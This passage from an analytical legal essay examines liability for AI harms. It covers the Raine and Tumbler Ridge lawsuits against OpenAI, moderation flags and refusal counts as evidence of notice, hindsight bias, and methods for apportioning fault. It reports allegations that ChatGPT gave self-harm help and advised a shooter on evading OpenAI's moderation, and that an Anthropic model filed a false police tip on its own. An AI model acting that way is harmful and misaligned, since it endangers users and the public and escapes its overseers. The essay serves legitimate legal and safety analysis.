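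These arguments can both be right, because they concern different parts of a negligence claim. Notice helps to show that the harm was foreseeable, while a working safeguard helps to show reasonable care. A developer that uses its refusal records to prove care is therefore also providing dated evidence of the danger.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for schoolwork in September 2024, and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents found the conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. No court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

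Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages and images for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text and had stored their son's age, 16. According to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, the amended complaint accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct, a more serious charge than the "reckless indifference" in the original.

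OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that, in its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. TechSpot adds that OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, including use it called unforeseeable, and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company has given the court the transcripts.

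The argument about the terms is weak, because OpenAI's monitor has a category for the use that OpenAI calls unforeseeable. The argument about causation is more serious, because a person with a long history of suicidal thoughts might have died even without ChatGPT. But under California law, the test is generally whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so an earlier illness doesn't defeat the claim by itself.

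The 100 referrals to help are evidence of some care. But even if each was a response to a different flagged message, most of the 377 flagged messages would have received no referral. The two figures come from opposing parties and may count different things, so the full transcripts are better evidence than either figure.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits, including this one, in a single proceeding at the end of January. By 1 December there were 33, before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, strict product liability would not apply, and the families would rely more on showing what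 OpenAI knew or should have known. No court appears to have ruled on what the flags prove.

### What the 377 flags could show

An investigator should first establish when the scores were produced. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so anyone who has the chats can run them through it afterwards. Scores produced that way would show what the tool could detect, but not what OpenAI had on record while Adam was alive. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked him in real time. They also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests they don't know whether OpenAI ran one. OpenAI's server logs should settle this if nobody has altered them.

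The scores also need interpreting. More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of the 377, scored 50% or less. If the scores are well calibrated, about half of the messages scored at 50% really concern self-harm, and nine in ten of those scored at 90%. On that assumption, the expected number of correct flags is at least:

(158 × 0.5) + (23 × 0.9) ≈ 100

The 158 messages are those that scored between 50% and 90%. The score measures what a message is about, not how likely its writer is to die, so a school essay on suicide could also score highly. Still, a hundred messages about self-harm from one teenager would be alarming.

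A low score can also mislead. The last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm, according to his parents. That score weakens the argument that OpenAI's system recognised the emergency that night, but it strengthens the argument that the monitor was inadequate, because months of earlier messages pointed to what the image meant. A monitor that scores each item separately and never adds up the results for one user can produce hundreds of flags without identifying a person in danger.

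The flags' effects matter at least as much as their number. If the flags were used only to produce statistics, they protected nobody. OpenAI should have records if they switched the conversation to stricter rules or sent it to a reviewer. In their account of the flags, the parents describe only automated systems and mention no employee who read the messages.

Reviewing every flag might not have been feasible. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If one in a thousand set off a self-harm flag in a given week, and a reviewer needed five minutes for each person, the reviews would take 75,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 1,875 people. That would be expensive even for a company of OpenAI's size, but the company could start with known minors who set off twenty flags a week.

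Software can also respond without a reviewer by ending a conversation, showing a helpline or alerting a parent. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam's death, and now notifies parents of safety concerns about their teenagers' use. California law bars the use of such later precautions to prove earlier negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that the bar doesn't apply to strict product liability. How far a jury can rely on the parental alerts may therefore depend on the disputed question of whether ChatGPT is a product.

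### Refusals in long conversations

A refusal early in a conversation is weak evidence of what the system will do two hundred messages later. In a post on the day the lawsuit began, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions", and that ChatGPT might first point a user to a helpline but eventually give an answer that goes against those safeguards.

The parents also cite OpenAI's own test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question. It scored 73.5% in a later test with several rounds of conversation. If the later test also used harder questions, longer conversations explain only part of the drop.

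The dates matter most in determining what OpenAI knew. OpenAI published the lower score and the post in August 2025. It wrote in the post that it had learned of the problem "over time", which could mean before or after April. If an internal test had shown the weakness in 2024, the test would be much stronger evidence of notice than the flags, because the people who ran it would have seen the result.

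The number of refusals also depends on the developer's rules. The parents allege that OpenAI originally had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 it told the model to stay in the conversation and give users room to feel heard. They say OpenAI made the change to keep people using the product. But the change also has a respectable reason, since a suicidal person may be left with nobody to talk to if a chatbot cuts them off, so a lack of refusals isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. That reason only justifies a chatbot that withholds dangerous help while it keeps talking, and the parents allege that ChatGPT provided such help. Internal messages about why OpenAI changed the rule would be better evidence of its priorities than any count of refusals.

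### When a company knows something

Companies store far more information than their employees have read, but courts usually decide what a company knew by looking at what its people knew. Under American agency law, a company is generally treated as knowing facts that an employee learns and that matter to the employee's job. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement on agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. On that view, a score from OpenAI's software does not by itself mean that OpenAI knew what a flagged message said.

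A developer that never read its flags can still be found negligent, because negligence normally requires only constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable company in the same position would have found out. A company that builds a monitor to detect suicidal users and then never looks at the results will struggle to explain why it could not have known. Courts may also treat someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as if they knew.

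In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to go that far. Counting an AI system's flags toward what its developer knew would extend the idea further, because the court was adding up the knowledge of people.

In the Singapore case Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), a fault on a currency exchange let B2C2's automated trading program sell at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether B2C2 had known of the other side's mistake, the court looked mainly at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program. Under this approach, a chatbot's self-harm monitor would show that its designers expected some users to be suicidal, but not that they knew about Adam Raine.

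General knowledge of that kind may be enough for a claim that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate, but other claims require more. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack, even though the companies knew in general that the Islamic State used their platforms. For punitive damages against a company, California law also requires that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, approved it, or knowingly disregarded the danger. A warning to an executive might establish this, but a flag that nobody read can't do so by itself.

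### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI staff saw the Tumbler Ridge shooter's flagged account before the attack. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed six people at a school and died by suicide. OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. The shooter later opened a second account.

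Survivors, victims' families and the province have sued in federal court in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were present at the shooting allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), OpenAI says its reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that it requires before going to the police.

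The ban is better evidence of notice than the 377 flags in the Raine case, because people had assessed this account and thought it dangerous enough to close. But it doesn't show that they foresaw an attack, since the shooting came about eight months later and a company may ban someone for violent fantasies without believing that the person will act on them. The reviewers' notes from June, with the messages they read and their reasons for deciding against a report, would be the most valuable record in the case.

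OpenAI also relies on its refusals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These counts don't show how many dangerous prompts ChatGPT answered. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of dangerous requests would still let through about two for every 1,800 it refuses, and a much worse safeguard could have produced the same count if the shooter had asked more often. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on avoiding OpenAI's moderation, and if that is true, even one such answer could outweigh many refusals.

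The dates of the refusals matter too. Those before the ban help explain why OpenAI closed the first account. Any after it would raise the question of why OpenAI did not recognise the same person from hundreds of refusals on a second account. OpenAI says that the shooter complained about newer versions of ChatGPT, threatened to switch to another AI model and then cut their use of ChatGPT by over 90%. This is good evidence against the claim that updates in autumn 2025 had made violent content easier to get, although a fall in total use doesn't show what the remaining conversations were about.

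### Is there a duty to act on a flagged account?

Knowing about a danger does not always create a legal duty to prevent it. American law generally does not require people to protect others from a third person's violence unless they have a special relationship with either the violent person or the potential victim.

The best-known exception is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the same court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood about a released juvenile offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there.

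OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it has no such duty, because it isn't a psychotherapist whose patient has threatened a readily identifiable person. This argument is strong under current law. A therapist examines the patient and is trained to judge threats, while OpenAI may not know who is typing. Reports of the flagged chats also describe violent scenarios but mention no named victim. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI took on part of the therapist's role when it appointed reviewers and set its own threshold for calling the police. But a party that volunteers to protect others is usually liable to them only if it made the danger worse, it took over someone else's duty, or they relied on its protection. The people of Tumbler Ridge probably did not know that OpenAI reviewed anyone's chats.

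Even if OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, it could still be liable for what ChatGPT wrote. The law treats helping with a crime differently from failing to stop a stranger's crime. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of both negligence and aiding and abetting the shooter.

In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues more broadly that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It can't deny knowledge as easily in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had debated whether to make a report.

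After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Altman published a letter saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The letter's legal effect may depend on where the trial takes place. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases. The province's Apology Act prevents courts from using an apology as proof of fault.

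### Privacy and false reports

A duty to report would affect many people who never hurt anyone. Users tell chatbots about violent fantasies, abusive partners and thoughts of suicide, partly because they think nobody is listening. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. The policy is defensible because a police visit can make a suicidal person's crisis worse, and fear of one could stop others from asking for help. These reasons are much less persuasive as a case against alerting a teenager's parents.

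The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, restricts when providers may disclose users' messages. It allows them to alert the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. OpenAI cited the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and she allowed only narrow redactions. Her ruling concerns court records, so it offers little guidance on how closely a company may monitor its living users.

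False reports are the harder problem, because planned killings are rare. If a company with 900 million users wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them, the police would receive 9,000 false reports. Each could send armed officers to the home of someone who had been writing a crime novel, and the police would have more trouble finding the few reports that mattered.

AI systems can add to the problem by contacting the police themselves. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three others filed against several AI companies, cites an ABC News report that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. No employee had reviewed a user's account and decided to report it, so the incident is more an argument against letting models file reports alone than against human referrals.

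The case for a duty to report is strongest once trained reviewers have read the messages and judged that an attack is likely. Few accounts would reach that stage, and a mistaken report would at least be based on a person's reasoning. US law already requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, though they don't have to search for it. If a similar rule covered planned violence, the dispute over Tumbler Ridge would depend on what the reviewers concluded in June 2025. A flag that no employee had read would not trigger the duty unless the law also treated what software detects as the company's knowledge.

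## Dividing responsibility and correcting for hindsight

A jury, arbitrator or manager dividing responsibility among the user, the deployer and the developer reads the records after the harm, already knowing which warning was right. Experiments show how much that knowledge changes people's judgment of the same conduct. They also show that people judge a person differently when a machine was involved.

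### Missing what an AI flagged

The clearest experiments concern radiologists. For a study in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in an invented malpractice suit. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one suit (652 jurors) and a cancer in the other (682 jurors). Within each suit the mistake was always the same, but the jurors read one of five accounts of the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided with the patient:

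| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, a correct AI flag raised the share of jurors against the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points. Some of that increase is reasonable, because the flag is evidence that the scan showed something. But software that flags half of all scans will catch most bleeds, so a correct flag means little until jurors know how often the software is wrong. When jurors learned that half of its flags were false, the increase disappeared. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein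 suggests that without such information, people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

Error rates can also mislead jurors in the radiologist's favour. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, an AI that cleared every scan would be wrong about 1% of the scans it cleared. The 1% figure doesn't show that the AI is any good or that the bleed was hard to see, yet telling jurors about it cut the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34%. A flag that is right half the time is also a strong reason to look again. On the assumptions used earlier, it is about five times as likely to be right as a block by Claude Code's full monitoring system. Jurors also need the base rate, and probably some help interpreting the numbers.

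In March 2026 the same group published a second experiment, in Nature Health, which varied the radiologist's conduct instead. A patient with signs of a stroke needed a scan to rule out bleeding before receiving t-PA, a drug that makes bleeds worse. The AI correctly flagged bleeding on the scan, but the radiologist reported none, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag. Only 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag.

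Negligence concerns the care a person took, so jurors can fairly give credit for a second reading even though it repeated the mistake. The experiment can't show which part of the procedure led jurors to give that credit. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, acknowledges that having the radiologist give an opinion before using the AI may be enough. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that the study did not examine the jurors' reasons.

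A company could collect similar evidence about its engineers. Before showing them the monitor's verdict, it could ask what the command will delete and log the answer with its time. Engineers couldn't do this for sixty prompts a day, but they could for the few that touch live data. The answer would show whether an engineer who overrode the monitor understood the danger or made an honest mistake.

### Hindsight

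All these jurors knew that a patient had come to harm. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how such knowledge affects judgments of negligence. In their study, 76 Stanford students heard half an hour of testimony about a city's new drawbridge. Ice or a loose boat could get stuck under it in winter and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. By the Hand test, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 10%.

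One group heard the evidence as a planning committee, before any flood, and 6 of its 25 members (24%) chose to hire the operator. The others heard nearly the same evidence as jurors, after a flood in the bridge's first winter. Of these 51 jurors, 29 (57%) held the city liable for negligence for not hiring an operator, the same choice most of the committee had made.

For about half of the jurors, the judge added a warning that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who didn't.

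The students decided alone, without the discussion a real jury has. They also weren't told that the plaintiff has to prove the case, which may have made the gap larger than it would be in court. But Bigus and Georgiou cite later studies of negligence that found the same effect.

*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two errors that someone investigating an override could make. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome look more predictable than it was, so an investigator may believe that the 61st prompt obviously differed from the first sixty. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless, so the investigator may think badly of the engineer simply because the database is gone.

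The first error is familiar in radiology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a professional who missed it. An investigator who searches a log for the deletion that caused the incident is in a similar position, because the search finds in a second an entry that the engineer saw among many other prompts during a long day.

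There is a reasonable argument for giving outcomes some weight. *Hindsight Evidence*, in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering what an outcome can reveal about the earlier risk. Suppose experts thought the yearly chance of a flood was either 2% or 20%, and considered both equally likely. A flood in the first year would be evidence that the bridge was dangerous, because it would make the 20% estimate ten times as likely as the 2% estimate, raising its probability from 50% to 91%.

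It is not evidence that the city should have known this beforehand, which a plaintiff must show to prove negligence. Likewise, the loss of a database can help show that an agent's design was unsafe, but it is much weaker evidence against an engineer who had to decide without knowing the outcome.

### When a person and a machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five studies about cars that kill a pedestrian. In most of the cars, one driver steered and a second could intervene. Each could be a human or a machine. When the second driver wrongly overrode a correct first driver, participants mainly blamed the second, whether human or machine. When both failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

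The difference came from leniency towards the machine. On a 100-point scale, a machine driver received 68 points of blame when its backup was another machine, but only 57 when its backup was a human who also failed. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will put too little pressure on carmakers as a result. The evidence for this concern is weaker than their first results suggest. In the first two studies, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine. In the last, which used a representative sample of 2,000 Americans and accounts that looked like newspaper articles, the gap was only 2.6 points.

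The engineer in the invented case failed in both ways, by not stopping the agent's mistake and by overriding a monitor that was right. Participants in these studies would probably have blamed the engineer heavily for the override alone.

A court can't order software to pay, so any blame that jurors feel towards an AI has to go to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested who receives it. For two of four scenarios, each of 199 American mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that supplied it. They then divided it again after learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault. Before learning this, 36% blamed the AI in at least one scenario. In a scenario where the AI deleted business data after the victim ignored two emails recommending backups, jurors assigned the AI some fault in 37% of judgments.

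Three jurors who began with the same division of fault in another scenario show what happened next:

| | Victim | User | Supplier | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| First juror, after removal of the AI | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Second juror | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| Third juror | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to its supplier. The second increased everyone's share proportionally. The third raised the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the supplier's.

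In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share ended up with the victim or the user. Treating the second juror's division as a problem in all these cases is right only if the supplier should answer for everything its AI does. The victim or the user received more than a proportional increase in blame in 27% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. This lower figure is better evidence that jurors shift blame towards people, while the higher one shows how often a supplier would avoid part of the liability that some legal theories would assign to it in full.

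### What to show the people who judge

These results suggest that, to present an override log fairly, safeguards against hindsight bias should change what people see and what they have to do, since a warning about hindsight had no effect in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment.

The file should state the monitor's predictive value for the kind of action in dispute, preferably as a count, such as "of 100 blocks like this one, about nine were right". The figure must be one the engineer could have known or learned from experience.

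A review of override logs should also include overrides that did no harm. Investigators usually open a log because of an accident, so they study only the override that ended badly. If nine blocks in 100 are right and engineers override all 100, 91 of the overrides are harmless, and in many of them the engineer may have clicked just as fast as in the one that led to the accident. Reading those entries is the best protection against outcome bias, because they show the same conduct without the loss.

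An investigator could show reviewers the record only up to the override, so that they judge the engineer by what the engineer knew at the time. Suppose the investigator mixes the fatal override with 19 harmless ones, removes the outcomes, and asks each reviewer to pick the one they would have stopped. If the reviewers were guessing, about one in 20 would pick the fatal one. If they do no better than that with plenty of time and a quiet room, it's hard to fault an engineer who had neither. If most of them pick it, the engineer can still point to the working conditions, but can't claim that nothing distinguished this block from the others.

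Courts would find it difficult to keep the outcome from jurors. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss two-stage trials, in which jurors would decide on negligence before learning the outcome, but jurors can guess from the lawsuit that an accident happened. A file of 20 overrides reduces this problem because its readers may know that something went wrong without knowing which override was involved. A company's own investigator or an expert witness could use such a file today. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest verdict forms that require jurors to write down other ways the events could have ended. In earlier experiments, requiring people to state such alternatives reduced hindsight bias, but merely asking them to imagine some did not.

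### Which precautions count

After an accident, people can think of many things that would have prevented it. The customer could have kept a copy of the database, or the engineer could have been on holiday. A fair division of responsibility should count against each party only the precautions it failed to take that someone could reasonably have demanded beforehand.

By that standard, three precautions count in the invented case. The engineer could have read the prompt with ordinary attention. The company could have given the agent narrower permissions. The developer could have built in an undo delay of some hours, so that anyone who noticed a deletion could cancel it before it took effect. A full investigation of all 61 prompts doesn't count, because nobody had time for that.

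The fair measure of the engineer's precaution is the chance that an ordinary check would have caught this deletion. Refusing to override any block would certainly have saved the database, but if most blocks are false, an engineer who never overrides one can't do the job.

Assume that chance is 0.14, close to the 13.6% of testers who stopped a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Assume also that narrower permissions would have prevented the loss with probability 0.6 and the undo delay with probability 0.5, and that the three would have worked or failed independently. The chance that at least one of them would have worked is then:

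1 − (0.86 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.828

The remaining 0.172 is the chance that the database would have been lost even if everyone had taken reasonable care.

### The Shapley value

The three probabilities can't serve directly as shares because the precautions overlap. In many cases where the undo delay would have saved the database, narrower permissions would have too, and it is unclear which party should answer for those cases. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem, for dividing a group's gains among its members. His method adds the parties one at a time, measures how much each one increases the total, and averages the results over every possible order.

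If the deployer comes first, its permissions raise the chance of safety from 0 to 0.6. If it comes after the developer, half of the accidents are already prevented, so it adds only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If it comes last, it adds 0.6 × 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.258. Three parties can come in six orders:

| Order | User adds | Deployer adds | Developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, deployer, developer | 0.140 | 0.516 | 0.172 |
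| User, developer, deployer | 0.140 | 0.258 | 0.430 |
| Deployer, user, developer | 0.056 | 0.600 | 0.172 |
| Deployer, developer, user | 0.028 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Developer, user, deployer | 0.070 | 0.258 | 0.500 |
| Developer, deployer, user | 0.028 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| **Average** | **0.077** | **0.422** | **0.329** |
| **Share of 0.828** | **9%** | **51%** | **40%** |

Of the $50,000 loss, the engineer's share would be about $4,650, the company's $25,500 and the developer's $19,850.

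Suppose the screen said that the command would delete the live customer database, and an ordinary reader would have stopped it with probability 0.9. The same steps give the user about 51%, the deployer 28% and the developer 22% (over 100% in total because of rounding). The engineer's share rises to about $25,250, although neither the company nor the developer did anything better.

The wording of the warning can justify that change, but hindsight can also cause it if nobody guards against it. A juror who thinks "anyone who looked would have seen it" has in effect replaced 0.14 with 0.9, even though the screen may have said only "Allow this command?".

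All these inputs are assumptions, and courts use no such formula. Even the 0.14 is an average over early and late prompts. If the chance at the 61st prompt was 0.05, the engineer's share falls to about 3%. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an undo delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and the person most likely to notice is the engineer who has just approved it without reading the prompt. If the delay would have worked with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, the developer's share drops from 40% to 18% and the company's rises to 69%.

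A deeper objection is that the method measures only how much each precaution would have helped, not how bad it was to leave it out. A developer that considered an undo delay and rejected it to save a day's work gets the same share as one that honestly believed customers had backups. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment tells juries to consider both the strength of the causal connection and the nature of the conduct, including whether the person knew of the risk. The Shapley value covers only the strength of the causal connection, and only among parties that failed to take reasonable care. If the engineer read the prompt with ordinary attention and still missed the danger, the engineer is excluded from the calculation, and the company and the developer divide the loss 56% to 44%.

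The calculation is most useful in a negotiation or an internal review, where it makes people state their disagreement as a number. An insurer that wants to assign half of the loss to the engineer would have to argue that an ordinary check had about a 90% chance of success, and the company's records could contradict that.

### Audita

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a more automatic way to assign responsibility from the records of groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and a Merkle tree protects the record. After an accident, the program discards commands with no causal path to the harm. It then changes the remaining actions and reruns the system to see whether the harm still occurs. Finally, it checks whether each party broke a duty registered beforehand.

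Audita gives each party a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. The degree is 1 if changing that party's action alone would have prevented the harm, and ½ if two commands were each enough to cause it, so that both would have had to change. These degrees are not shares. In the invented case, a refusal by the engineer, narrow enough permissions or a timely undo would each have saved the database. If the record covered all three, each party's degree would be 1, and a court could not use those degrees to decide how to divide $50,000.

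Audita adds a distinction between causing harm and being at fault. A party that broke a duty without affecting the outcome gets a finding of breach but no responsibility for the harm. If a party caused the harm while following its duties, it counts as involved but not culpable, and Du and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, even insiders who sign malicious messages can't get such a party found culpable. They criticise the Shapley value as "blind to duty" because it can spread responsibility to parties that did nothing wrong. The calculation above avoids this because it starts from a decision about which precautions were reasonable.

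In their tests on failures of language-model agents, the version of Audita that is given no correct answers had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. The Shapley value did better on the smallest of three models. The researchers defined the correct answers with the same kind of duties and degrees of responsibility that Audita computes, so the results show that the program applies its definition well but don't show whether the definition is fair.

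Any company that asks a chatbot to summarise an incident should worry that it may name a culprit when there is none. In 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, language models named a culprit every time, even though the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita named nobody.

The system's main weakness is its list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causes fixed and changed only the duties, the findings of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. A company that registers the rule "investigate every block for ten minutes" will find its engineer in breach after almost any accident. The program can also use only recorded information, which may not include a manager's spoken instruction to hurry. An exact rerun requires software that behaves the same way each time, and an engineer's decisions can't be rerun that way. Du and Chen tested the system only in simulations, and they present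 its findings as evidence for courts, not as a division of legal liability.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, take a simpler approach for AI agents that defend computer networks. Their score for the deployer's accountability rises if the agent acted outside its authorised limits, if required safeguards failed, or if a qualified person had little chance to intervene in time. The last condition reverses the moral crumple zone, because a person's lack of control counts against the organisation. But the score measures the chance to intervene partly by how quickly people respond to alerts, so the engineer's four-second click could look like excellent oversight. Kang and colleagues call the score a measurement model and "not a damages function".

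### Simpler rules

Estimating probabilities and rerunning systems cost money, and for small losses the inquiry could cost more than the damage. Simpler rules avoid most of that work. The table assumes that the lost database belonged to a customer who did nothing wrong, and that the loss would otherwise divide 9%, 51% and 40%:

| Rule | Who bears the $50,000 | Main point in its favour | Main unfairness |
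|---|---|---|---|
| The last person to act pays | The engineer | The log usually contains the name | It ignores the permissions, the missing undo function and the sixty earlier prompts |
| The developer always pays | The developer | The customer need not prove carelessness | The developer pays for permissions it did not choose |
| The deployer pays and can recover from others | The company, which may get about $19,850 back from the developer | The customer can claim from the firm it dealt with | The company bears the developer's part if it can't prove its claim |
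| Each pays its own share | All three, in proportion | Nobody pays for another's fault | The customer loses any share that its debtor can't pay |

The rule about the last person resembles an older rule in the common law. In Davies v. Mann (1842), a wagon ran over a donkey whose owner had carelessly left it tied up on a public road. The owner still won because the wagon driver could have avoided the accident. The later doctrine of "last clear chance" kept careless victims from losing their claims entirely, until comparative fault largely replaced it. The doctrine also required that the person blamed had a clear chance to prevent the harm, which an engineer at the 61st prompt may not have had. Using it as a general rule for AI incidents would formalize the moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

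A better justification for strict developer liability is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Nguyen and colleagues cite the California judge Roger Traynor, who argued this in a 1944 case about an exploding bottle. The argument works well when every copy of a product has the same defect. Strict liability is less fair when a company gives an agent access to live databases against the developer's advice, because careful customers then pay higher prices to help cover the harm caused by careless ones.

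Making the deployer pay first seems the fairest simple rule for a case like this one. The company chose the agent, its permissions and the engineer's workload, and the customer shouldn't have to work out which firm wrote which part of the software. Employers are already generally liable in a similar way for mistakes their human employees make at work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, Spencer v. Johnson, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added these shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant pay the full damages. In the invented case, the engineer's 9% and the company's 51% add up to just over 60% before rounding, so a small change in a guessed probability could decide whether the customer can collect everything from the company.

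The company should be able to recover its loss from the engineer only for conduct as serious as knowingly ignoring a clear warning. Otherwise, the last person involved could again bear the whole loss. The company also needs a realistic claim against the developer. That claim can fail because the contract excludes it, or because only the developer has the design documents that show what an undo delay would have cost. A large developer can usually impose such an exclusion on a small customer, which then can't use its right to recover in practice.

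Nguyen and colleagues would let the victim collect the full compensation from any company or user that supplied or used generative AI carelessly. This helps when jurors have moved the AI's blame to a user with no money, but not when they have moved it to the victim. In 24% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors moved blame to the victim and none to the user. Jurors might also invent some fault for a rich company to make sure the victim gets paid. In the experiment, jurors who learned of rules with fault thresholds for compensation crossed them in 3.9% of judgments, compared with 2.3% among those who learned of rules without them. One juror who crossed a threshold cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". The sample was too small to exclude a larger effect, and no real victim was present.

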